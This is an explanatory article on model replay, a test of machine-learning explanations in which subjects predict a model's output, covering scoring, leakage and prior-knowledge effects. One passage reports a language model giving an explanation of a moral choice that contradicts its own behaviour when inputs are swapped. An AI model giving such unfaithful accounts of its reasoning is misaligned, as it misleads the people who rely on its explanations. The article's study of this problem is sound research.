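# Model replay: testing local explanations by asking people to predict the model's output

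## What is model replay?

Model replay, also called forward simulation or forward prediction, is a test for explanations of machine-learning models. A person, called the subject, sees an input to the model and an explanation of what the model did with it, and has to guess the model's output. If subjects guess well, researchers take this as evidence that the explanation is good. In some recent studies, the subject is a language model instead of a person. A subject who already knows the task may guess the output without help from the explanation, which makes the results harder to interpret.

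### A classifier and its explanation

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and a sentiment classifier sorts texts by whether they express a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) trained a small neural network as a sentiment classifier on 1,072 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. It correctly labelled about 83% of the reviews it had not seen before.

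People can't read the reasons for a label off such a network, because it stores what it has learned in a large number of numerical weights, many of which contribute to every label. This makes the network a black-box model. People can see the review that goes in and the label that comes out, but they can't interpret the arithmetic in between.

A local explanation is information about why the model gave its output for one particular input, such as a single film review. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. According to *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023), one of the main arguments for local explanations is that a global explanation of a complex black box may be too hard to obtain. The most common kind of local explanation is feature attribution, which gives each feature of the input, such as each word in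 a film review, a score for its contribution to the output. A positive score means the word pushed the classifier towards the label it gave, a negative score means it pushed the other way, and zero means it made no difference.

There are several ways to get the scores. The simplest is to delete a word and see what happens. If *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen label *ŷ* for the review *x*, then the score of a word *w* is

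*p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without *w*).

Suppose the classifier gives a review a 90% probability of being positive, but only 70% when the word "hilarious" is removed. The word's score is the difference, 0.20.

A better-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME makes many copies of the review with words missing at random, asks the classifier for its output on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

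*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*),

where *f* is the black box, *π*ₓ measures closeness to the review *x*, *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in that neighbourhood, and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. In practice *g* is a weighted sum over a handful of words, and its weights are the attribution scores.

Both methods work from outside the classifier, so their scores can be inaccurate. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Replay tests whether people can use an explanation, which is separate from whether it is faithful.

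### One trial, step by step

Nguyen gives an example of a review that the classifier got wrong. The reviewer calls Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive and says he can be hilarious, but warns that this film has none of the laughs. The review is labeled negative in the data, but the classifier labeled it positive. The explanation method listed "funniest" and "hilarious" among the important words for this classification, and "disappointment" among the highest-ranking words against it.

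In the replay task that Nguyen ran with online crowdworkers, a subject would see this review with its top ten or twenty words highlighted, but not the classifier's output. The subject would guess whether the classifier labeled the review positive or negative, and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. Anyone who reads the review can tell that the reviewer disliked the film. But the highlighted words are words of praise, so a careful subject might reason that they led the classifier to the wrong label, and answer "positive".

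The researcher then compares that answer with the classifier's output. The two match, so the subject scores a correct replay. The researcher doesn't use the true label in this comparison, so a subject who answered "negative" would have failed the trial despite understanding the review correctly.

Crowdworkers are used to labelling texts, so they could easily label these themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Nguyen therefore included examples of the classifier's mistakes in both the instructions and the test questions, which made up an opening quiz and then one in every five items. The reviews were also deliberately chosen to include both correct and incorrect predictions by the classifier. Five workers judged each item, at three cents per judgement, and 445 people made 8,100 judgements on the film reviews alone.

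The highlights in this task show only the words that supported the classifier's prediction, so a subject reading the Steve Martin review would not learn from them that "disappointment" counted against that prediction.

### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) is the usual reference for classifying such tests. It argued that the field had little agreement on what made a model interpretable and relied on a feeling of "you'll know it when you see it". It proposed sorting evaluations by whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

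Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in the job it is meant for, with people who do that job. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors should use it to diagnose patients. If a program gives homework hints, the evaluation should measure whether students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success here as strong evidence because it bears directly on the system's purpose, but such studies take a lot of time and effort.

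Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task. Lay people can take part, so recruiting is cheaper and studies can have more subjects. Experimenters can also control factors that a hospital would not let them control, such as the complexity of each case. The drawback is that the task no longer serves a real goal, since nobody needs to know how a classifier labelled a film review.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property as a proxy for quality instead of testing people, such as how few features an explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model in question, though it may also suit a method that is still immature or a case where experiments on people would be unethical. Nguyen's paper includes a test of this sort alongside the crowdwork, which deletes the top-ranked words one at a time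 and counts how many must be removed before the classifier changes its label.

Replay is a human-grounded evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim call it forward simulation, or forward prediction. The subject sees an input together with an explanation and has to work out what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is right. They also list a simpler experiment in which people see two explanations and choose the better one. Forward simulation requires people to use an explanation rather than only say which one they prefer. The property being tested is often called simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calls a model simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs".

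The list also includes counterfactual simulation, a term whose meaning has since shifted in the literature. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the subject sees an explanation, an input and the model's output, and has to say what must change for the model to give a different output. With the Steve Martin review, a subject might propose deleting "funniest" and "hilarious" to make the verdict negative. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) still uses the term this way. Its 340 participants predicted a neural network's output for wines or mushrooms, and in the counterfactual part they had to change one attribute so that the output flipped. They did worse at this than at forward simulation, which the study attributes to the need to reason backwards from a result.

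In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the same term names a different task. The experimenter changes the input, and the subject uses an explanation for the original input to predict the output on the altered version. For example, the experimenter could replace "hilarious" with "tedious" in the review and ask the subject to predict the classifier's new output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses the term the same way, with a language model as the subject. The subject is given another model's answer to one question about a passage, with or without an explanation, and predicts that model's answer to a second question about the same passage. This later sense is a variant of replay because the subject still predicts an output. The 2017 task is closer to editing, so it seems best to distinguish the two tasks.

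### Where the name comes from

The phrase "model replay" appears in Akhavan Rahnama's survey of ways to evaluate local explanations. The survey mainly concerns what it calls the blame problem, the uncertainty over whether the explanation, the model or the human subject caused a poor result. It treats replay as one of the most common human tests and credits the idea of human-based evaluation to a 2016 paper by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo. It cites three studies as having used replay: Nguyen's, the LIME paper, and a set of experiments on apartment prices. Only some of these attributions are correct.

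The 2016 paper, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, is about summarising large datasets. Its method picks out typical examples, or prototypes, and also examples that the prototypes fail to represent, which it calls criticisms. The link with replay is a definition. Kim and colleagues call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results", and that is very nearly a description of the test. (A textbook chapter, *Interpretability*, offers a similar definition, in terms of how consistently a human can predict a model's result.)

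The experiment that accompanied the definition tested whether examples convey what a group looks like. Subjects saw a picture of an animal and had to decide which of six groups it belonged to, such as red fox or kit fox, after looking at prototypes, prototypes with criticisms, a random sample, or all the images. The paper's account of this pilot, reproduced in Jitkrittum's (2017) journal-club slides of the same title, gives four participants, though the authors' own slides give three. They did best with prototypes and criticisms together, at 87.5% correct, against 56% with all the images. This is a respectable test, but the right answer was the animal's actual group, and there was no classifier whose output subjects had to predict from a local explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim are the better source for a definition of replay as researchers now run it, and Been Kim is an author of both papers.

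Of the three studies said to use model replay, only Nguyen's fits the definition exactly. In the apartment experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to guess a model's predictions, but showed them the model itself, with no local explanation. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues gave people three tasks, none of which involved predicting a model's output.

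In the first task, crowdworkers chose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was trained on the raw posts, the other on a version without many of the accidental clues, such as header information and the names of frequent posters. The first was more accurate on held-out posts from the same source (94.0% against 88.6%), but much less accurate on web pages about religion from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). The crowdworkers saw the words that each classifier relied on, side by side, and were good at judging which would do better in the real world.

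In the second task, researchers asked crowdworkers to repair the worse classifier. The crowdworkers looked at the important words for ten posts and marked the ones that should be removed, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, each taking under four minutes, the classifier did much better on the outside web pages.

For the third, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its twenty training pictures, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

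These are good experiments, but unlike replay, the LIME tasks need subjects to have prior knowledge. The crowdworkers could choose and repair classifiers because they knew enough about religion to see that "Posting" and "Host" have nothing to do with it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that people can use such knowledge to accept or reject a prediction. In replay, the same knowledge is a problem because it can raise or lower a subject's score for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

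Akhavan Rahnama's survey also swaps the participants in two of Doshi-Velez and Kim's categories, assigning experts to human-grounded evaluation and lay people to application-grounded evaluation. In the original, application-grounded evaluation has domain experts do real tasks, while human-grounded evaluation can use lay people for simplified ones. The mistake matters more for replay than it might elsewhere, because experts and lay people differ in what they already know.

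### Transparent models and opaque ones

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a test that would work equally well for a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation and for an explanation added to a black box afterwards. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) makes the same distinction, between a transparent model that supplies its own explanation and a separate system built on top of the predictive one. Replay can test both, but it is not quite the same test in each case.

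When a model is transparent, the subject can see the whole model on the screen. The apartment-price model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of the apartment by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone with enough patience could work out its prediction exactly. The explanation is the model itself, so it cannot be unfaithful. If people still guess badly, the likely reasons are that there is too much arithmetic, the display is confusing, or they are not paying attention.

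When the explanation is separate from an opaque model, it may also fail to match the model, and then a subject who follows it faithfully will mispredict the model's output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write *ŷ* for the neural network's prediction and *ỹ* for the prediction of the simpler model, a set of weights or a decision tree, that serves as its explanation. The subject's guess may agree with either. On any wine where *ŷ* and *ỹ* differ, a subject who applies the decision tree correctly will match the tree's prediction and get the network's wrong.

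Highlighted words help the subject even less, because they are not a rule that anyone could apply. The subject can see that "hilarious" mattered, but has to infer from their own understanding of the word that the classifier said "positive". That inference works only if the classifier has learned to treat the word in the same way.

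## What does a replay score measure?

A replay score measures how closely a subject's guesses match a model's outputs. For a classifier, it is the share of items on which they match. If *m*ᵢ is the model's output on item *i* and *u*ᵢ is the subject's guess, then over *N* items

replay score = (number of items where *u*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ) / *N*.

A subject whose predictions match the classifier's output on 15 of 20 film reviews scores 0.75. The score doesn't depend on the reviews' true labels. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a model that identifies birds, therefore recorded separately how often people picked the right bird.

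When the output is a number, such as an apartment price, people rarely guess it exactly. The usual score is therefore the absolute simulation error |*m* − *u*|, where *m* is the model's prediction and *u* is the subject's guess. If the model predicts $1.2 million and the subject guesses $1.05 million, the error is $150,000. Lower is better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this score and took a small error as a sign that people understood how the model worked.

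Neither score means much by itself, because people can often guess well without an explanation. Suppose subjects match the classifier on 0.60 of the same reviews when they see no explanation. This is the no-explanation baseline, and subtracting it leaves the explanation gain:

explanation gain = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15.

(For errors the subtraction runs the other way, since a good explanation should make them smaller.)

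A gain of 0.15 is more impressive when there was little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide it by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = explanation gain / (1 − baseline) = 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375.

A normalised gain of 1 means the explanations let people predict the output perfectly, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they misled people. Normalising can make a modest effect look large. When Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers, the raw gains were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the normalised gains were 11.0% to 36.5%.

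The normalised gain is also unstable when the baseline is high, as Mayne and colleagues warn. If subjects get 19 out of 20 right without help, one more correct guess gives a normalised gain of 1, and one fewer gives −1.

Both kinds of gain depend on the model and the subject as well as on the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a language model to behave more like its own stated rules. After the training, a second model that predicted the first one's behaviour without seeing the rule improved from 73.0% to 78.5%. The trained model had become easier to predict, which held down the normalised gain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used two language models as subjects. Explanations written after the answer raised the weaker subject's score by 0.315 on average, but the stronger one's by only 0.156, because the stronger subject already predicted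 fairly well without the same explanations. It would therefore be a mistake to compare gains from two studies as if they measured only the explanations.

### From a good score to an accurate explanation

According to Akhavan Rahnama, model replay rests on the assumption that an explanation can be considered accurate if people can promptly replay the model using it. This requires that the good guesses come from the explanation, and that an unfaithful explanation could not produce them. Measuring how much the explanation improves people's guesses helps with the first condition. The second is false, because unfaithful explanations can also produce good guesses. Nor does poor replay show that an explanation is inaccurate.

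An explanation can be entirely correct and still useless. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an extreme case. A neural network is a composition of functions, so one could explain any of its predictions by writing out the full chain of functions applied to the input. For a film review, this would mean many pages of multiplications. The explanation would be accurate and complete, but no subject could use it, so the explanation gain would be about zero. An explanation that people can read has to leave things out. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes the more general point that an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information by definition.

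According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a list of feature attribution scores doesn't in itself provide a way to predict an output. Suppose that three words contribute +0.20, +0.15 and −0.05 to the probability that a review is positive. Together they add 0.30, but the subject also needs to know the starting value. If it is 0.10, the total is 0.40 and the classifier outputs "negative", whereas a starting value of 0.45 gives a total of 0.75 and the output "positive". Even if the three scores were perfectly faithful in both cases, a subject who saw only the scores would have to guess.

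Conversely, an unfaithful explanation can produce perfect replay. If a review comes with the sentence "The classifier labelled this positive because it has an even number of words," every subject who reads it will correctly answer "positive", although the stated reason is nonsense.

That example is contrived, but Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that some explanation methods learn to do something similar. These methods train two neural networks together. The first, called the selector, picks the features that supposedly matter, and the second predicts the answer from those features alone. On images of handwritten digits, with the selector limited to a single pixel, the pair still got 96% of the digits right. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the result in its choice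 of pixel. A person who learned this code could identify the digits too, but would learn nothing about which parts of the image make a 3 look like a 3.

Jethani and colleagues also show that such methods can omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin level, doctors should look at a heart scan to judge the risk of death, but if the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The explanation could list the scan or the X-ray without mentioning troponin. Subjects might then predict the model's output well but badly misunderstand how the model works.

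### Leakage

An explanation leaks when it reveals the model's output without conveying how the model works. This can easily happen with LIME, which approximates a classifier near one input.

LIME estimates the probability that the classifier assigns to a label by adding the word weights to a starting value, called the intercept. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, users who received LIME explanations saw the words and their weights, the intercept, the sum of the weights and the predicted output.

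Suppose the display for a new review shows an intercept of 0.35, weights of +0.30 for "hilarious", +0.26 for "charming" and −0.05 for "slow", and a predicted probability of 0.86 that the review is positive. A subject asked how the classifier labelled this review can see that 0.86 is more than a half and answer without reading the review or considering the words. They will nearly always be right, except where LIME's estimate and the classifier's own probability fall on opposite sides of a half. Hiding the 0.86 wouldn't help much, because the subject could add up the other numbers. Hiding the intercept as well would prevent this, but the additive attributions alone may not determine the answer.

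For this reason, *Evaluating Explainable AI* calls the task trivial for many explanation methods. Its forward test therefore asked people to predict the model's output on inputs other than the ones explained. Across the paper's tests, LIME clearly helped only with tabular data.

Leakage isn't always a fault in the explanation, though. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a multiple-choice question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. A model chose "exhaustion", and the explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. This names the answer, but it also gives a reason for it. They estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time in a dataset of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, so discarding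 every explanation that leaks would leave very few to test.

Hase and colleagues sort the explanations instead. They count an explanation as leaking if the subject, which in most of their tests was a language model, can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. They then work out the explanation gain separately for the two groups and average the results, giving each group equal weight:

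leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain when leaking + gain when not leaking).

If 80 out of 100 explanations leak and have a gain of 0.30, while the other 20 have a gain of 0.05, the ordinary gain is 0.25 and the adjusted score is 0.175.

This is an improvement, but it only limits the influence of leakage, since the leaking group keeps any gain from revealing the answer. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) adds that the adjustment may fail when leakage is very common. If 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 3%. The same problem can arise when language models replace people as the subjects. In one set of tests in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), explanations that merely named the predicted class beat all the other concept-based methods.

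### Understanding, faithfulness or usefulness

Researchers who use replay disagree about what it is for. *Evaluating Explainable AI* uses it to test whether explanations help people understand why a model produces its outputs. Mayne and colleagues use it to measure faithfulness. Poché and colleagues use it to measure usefulness, which they contrast with how well an explanation reflects the model's internal decision process.

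The best reason to treat replay as a test of understanding is that asking people whether they understand works badly. An explanation can convince people without informing them, and they may not notice the difference. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that users of an explanation want to know how the model reached a decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was right.

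*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people without technical training overrate what they learn from explanations. Participants saw loan requests and a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The explanations came from SHAP, a feature-attribution method that takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. At several points, participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

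In the online study, 107 crowdworkers rated themselves 4.33 on average after seeing only the predictions, and 4.75 after exploring the explanations. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked and took an eight-question test. Six questions asked them to place the model's risk estimate for a borrower in one of five bands, and two asked which of three requests the model considered riskiest or safest. They answered 2.66 questions correctly on average, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing. Their average rating barely changed after the test, at 4.63, but fell to 3.64 when they saw their results. A supervised group of 40 people took more time and did slightly better, with an average of 2.85 correct answers. Their ratings also ended up lower than they had been after exploring the explanations.

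So people thought they understood the model much better than their predictions suggested, and a questionnaire alone would not have revealed this. The study provides less evidence about whether SHAP helped, because nobody took the test before seeing the explanations. Some of the final drop in confidence may also be a reaction to a bad mark.

Mayne and colleagues argue for treating replay as a test of faithfulness because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They test this with counterfactual simulation. In one example, the language model GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead, killing four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An observer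 who relied on the explanation would have predicted that it would again choose to continue.

This is good evidence that the explanation was unfaithful, and a survey of users' opinions would probably not have uncovered it. But a failed prediction of this kind is more informative than a successful one. If subjects predict well, the explanation may have described the model's real reasons or something that tends to accompany them. If subjects do no better than the baseline, the explanation may be faithful but too hard to use. A normalised gain of 1, which Mayne and colleagues label "perfectly faithful", means only that subjects predicted perfectly on the test inputs.

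An explanation can also score well by claiming very little. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) measures faithfulness by checking whether the behaviour an explanation implies occurs in cases chosen to fit that explanation's claims. The paper therefore separately reports how much relevant information each explanation contains.

Hong and Roth take a middle position. They accept that replay can be seen as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a human or a language model, but they use it to measure usefulness, because an explanation might help people even if it isn't strictly faithful. Usefulness seems to be the interpretation that needs the fewest extra assumptions, since the explanation gain is the amount by which the explanation improved people's predictions. It remains unclear whether an explanation that is useful for predicting a model is useful for anything else.

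### Predicting a model and making decisions with it

People rarely need to predict a model's output in real life, since they can usually see it. They are more likely to need help deciding whether to follow it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested experimentally whether results from the prediction task carry over to the decision task.

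In the replay experiment, 183 people looked at pictures of 24 plates of food and predicted whether an AI would decide that fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was simulated and was right 75% of the time. For half of the plates, the explanation was four other plates that the AI treated as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Subjects correctly predicted the AI's decision 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. This is a poor score, because the screen also showed the true fat content, and anyone who assumed the AI was always right would have scored 75%.

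In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content for themselves. Those without AI were right 46% of the time, those who saw only its recommendation 68%, and those who also saw an explanation 74%. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either kind of explanation. When it was wrong, people who saw similar plates still got 63% of the answers right, against 48% for people who saw ingredients. An explanation is supposed to help people notice the AI's mistakes, but the replay scores did not show this difference. People's preferences also changed between tasks, with 62% preferring the AI that showed similar plates in the replay task and 63% preferring the one that listed ingredients in the decision task.

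This evidence comes from one task with two kinds of explanation. The replay experiment found no difference between them, which is weaker evidence than if the worse explanation had scored higher. Still, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The apartment-price experiments had a similar result, in that people who could replay the model better did not make better use of its predictions.

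Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. Subjects in a replay task have to study the explanation because their whole job is to predict the AI, while people making a decision can glance at the recommendation and skip the rest. In a further study, eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the replay task. The researchers suspect that talking through each decision made the participants pay more attention to the explanations, but eleven people are too few to settle the matter.

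## How can prior knowledge distort the score?

Prior knowledge is what a subject knows or believes about the task, the data or the model before seeing the explanation. It can raise or lower a replay score, and it affects whether the subject can use the explanation at all. A poor explanation can therefore produce the same score as a good one that the subject misunderstands.

### The blame problem

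Akhavan Rahnama's survey at first defines the blame problem narrowly, as not knowing whether a poor result comes from the explanation or the black-box model. Suppose a neural network recognises a bird in a photograph, and LIME correctly marks the bird's body as important. A common check is to blank out the parts marked important and see whether the output changes. If the network still outputs "bird" with the body missing, the check counts against LIME, although the problem may lie in the network.

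In a survey that covers model replay, Akhavan Rahnama argues that researchers can't measure how much of a subject's success comes from prior knowledge of the data or the model. If subjects understand either one poorly, they will predict the model's output badly, and researchers will blame the explanation.

Akhavan Rahnama makes the argument in only a few sentences and ran no experiment with people to test it. The argument is also slightly too strong, because a no-explanation baseline measures how well people do from prior knowledge alone. But if adding an explanation barely improves their predictions, the baseline can't show whether the explanation was poor or the subjects couldn't follow it.

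*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports such a result. During training, participants could edit the inputs and watch how the model's predictions and explanations changed. They then tried to predict its output on new examples, and did only slightly better than random guessing. Explanations didn't help, even when the model was linear. The fault may lie with the explanations rather than the participants. A linear model is simple enough to explain exactly, but word weights may be a bad way to teach people a model that adds up a great many words.

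The same ambiguity arises when a language model makes the predictions instead of a person. Poché and colleagues point out that when an explanation produces only a small gain, it may have added little to the information the language model already had, or the language model may not have used the explanation.

### Credit for what people already knew

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit an explanation with what subjects already knew. An accurate sentiment classifier usually agrees with people about whether a review is favourable. Subjects who ignore the explanation and read only the review will therefore predict the classifier's output correctly most of the time, and a researcher without a baseline may conclude that the explanation helped.

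González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that subjects in Nguyen's study probably relied only on their prior knowledge, because the classifier behaved much as people would and no training phase taught subjects how the explanations related to its output. That seems too strong, since Nguyen's instructions and opening quiz included examples of the classifier's mistakes, which gave subjects some reason to look at the highlighted words. Still, a good score in such a study could come more from reading the reviews than from using the highlights.

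The same knowledge lowers the score when the classifier is wrong, as it was about the Steve Martin review. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted evaluations to depend only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of whether the model's prediction was correct. A replay score can't do that if subjects answer partly from what they believe to be true.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a task has two possible labels, that the model gives the right one a fraction *a* of the time, and that a subject who answers from belief alone is right a fraction *k* of the time. The subject matches the model when both are right and when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the match rate is

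*b* = *ak* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*).

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses the same formula to calculate how often a person and an image classifier would both be right or both be wrong by chance.

Suppose the model is 90% accurate. An expert who is right 95% of the time has a baseline of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. A novice who is right 60% of the time has a baseline of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The expert is 28 percentage points ahead before either sees an explanation.

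The expert's lead comes entirely from the items that the model gets right. On the model's mistakes, the expert matches it only 5% of the time and the novice 40%. If the model were right on exactly half of the items, the two effects would cancel out and both subjects would have a baseline of 0.5. (*Evaluating Explainable AI* balanced its items in this way.)

With an explanation, the subject might work out the model's output for certain on 30% of the trials. On the rest, the explanation doesn't help, and the subject relies on belief. If *s* is the share of trials where the explanation gives the answer, the score is *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*. The last row of the table shows a novice who can use the explanation on only 10% of trials.

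| Subject | Trials settled | Baseline | Score | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 30% | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Novice | 30% | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Novice | 10% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

When the explanation settles 30% of trials for both people, the expert has the higher score but the novice has three times the gain. Comparing scores would therefore favour an explanation tested on experts, while comparing gains would favour one tested on novices. The normalised gain is the same for both, because the gain equals *s*(1 − *b*) and dividing it by 1 − *b* leaves *s*.

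The novice in the last row might be struggling because they don't know what some of the features mean. Their gain of 0.04 is the same as the expert's, although the explanation settled three times as many trials for the expert. The novice's normalised gain is correctly 0.10, but it would also be 0.10 if the explanation were worse and settled only 10% of trials for everybody. The novice's baseline is 0.58 in either case, so we can't use it to tell whether the explanation was poor or the reader didn't know the features well enough.

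The example also assumes that people and models make unrelated mistakes, which is only roughly true. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with a score called error consistency. It has the same form as the normalised gain, with chance agreement as the baseline, so it is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same items. People and neural networks scored close to 0 on line drawings and on pictures that gave one object the texture of another. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of unusual images for testing vision models, produced values between 0.15 and 0.45. At 0.15, the novice's baseline would rise from 0.58 to 0.64, above what the novice in the last row scored with the explanation. Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline, since they can't calculate it reliably from the subject's and the model's accuracy.

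### Right answers, features and models

People can know several different things that matter for replay, although the example treats expertise as a single number. A subject reading the Steve Martin review might know that it is unfavourable, that "hilarious" is a word of praise, or that a simple classifier can be swayed by words of praise even when the reviewer says the film doesn't deserve them.

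Knowing the right answer helps people predict the model's output when the model is right and misleads them when it is wrong. This affects the score with or without an explanation, so a baseline without explanations will show the effect.

Knowledge of what the features mean is harder to measure, because a subject may need it only to interpret an explanation. A doctor and a lay person might be equally bad at guessing a medical model's predictions, but the doctor might learn much more from an explanation that lists blood markers. In a small study for *Transferable XAI* (2026), one participant trying to understand an AI's predictions about heart disease felt that knowing what the risk factors were would help.

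This knowledge can also mislead people when it is correct. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a language model whose explanation for an answer is that omnivores can use chopsticks. A subject then has to predict the model's answer to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" The subject knows that pigs are omnivores and predicts "yes". But if the model wrongly treats pigs as non-omnivores, it may answer "no", which is consistent with its explanation.

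The paper recommends that subjects follow the explanation wherever it is relevant and use their own knowledge only to fill the gaps, since checking what information the model has about every new case would take too long. This rule is sensible, but some wrong predictions will come from differences between the subject's general knowledge and the model's, and researchers may blame the explanation for them.

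Knowledge of how models work can help people anticipate mistakes, but they may apply it to the wrong model. Another participant in the *Transferable XAI* study had learned how much weight one AI gave each factor. When asked about a second AI, which weighted the factors differently, the participant multiplied the new patient's attributes by the first AI's weights.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue for describing people's formal knowledge (such as medical theory), practical skill with tools, and personal experience separately, instead of placing people on a single scale from novice to expert. People can have each of these in machine learning, in the subject of the data, or in the wider social setting. A cardiologist may know a lot of theory about the heart and none about neural networks, while a patient may have lived with heart disease for years without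 knowing the theory of either.

Few studies record enough to tell these apart. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 116 groups of participants, only 9 of which knew about both the medical domain and machine learning. Most of the studies hadn't checked what their participants knew about machine learning. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), most studies that do measure knowledge ask people to rate their own. These ratings may be inaccurate, since Chromik and colleagues' participants were bad at judging their own understanding of a model.

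The survey also suggests that differences in knowledge explain many of the inconsistent results in the field, which is plausible but hard to confirm from existing studies. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) found that explanations affected people's decisions very differently in a task about reoffending and a task about forest cover. People know different amounts about these subjects, but the tasks differ in other ways too. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) separated knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of birds by recruiting people with all four combinations of high and low knowledge. However, it relied on self-ratings and had only six people in each group.

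### Expecting the model to agree

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people predicting a model's output start from their own answer, rather than setting it aside to think about what the model would do. On their theory, people assume that an AI will judge as they do unless they have reason to think otherwise, much as they would with a stranger. The theory also holds that when people see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given.

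The theory concerns saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images that highlight the pixels that mattered most. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in response to evidence:

*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) *P*(*c* | *x*) / Σ *p*(*e* | *c*′, *x*) *P*(*c*′ | *x*).

*x* is the image, *e* is the saliency map and *c* is a label the model might have given. The prior *P*(*c* | *x*) is how likely the subject thinks that label is before seeing the map. *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) is how likely the subject would be to offer this map as a reason for the label, and it falls exponentially as the map becomes less similar to the one they would have drawn. The sum runs over all possible labels.

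Suppose a picture shows a toaster and a quill, and the map highlights the quill. One subject initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the model answered "toaster", but would be six times as likely to offer this map as a reason for "quill" as for "toaster". The subject's odds for "toaster" fall from 4:1 to 4:6, so they answer "quill". Another subject judges the map the same way but starts out 95% sure of "toaster". Their odds fall from 19:1 to 19:6, so they still answer "toaster".

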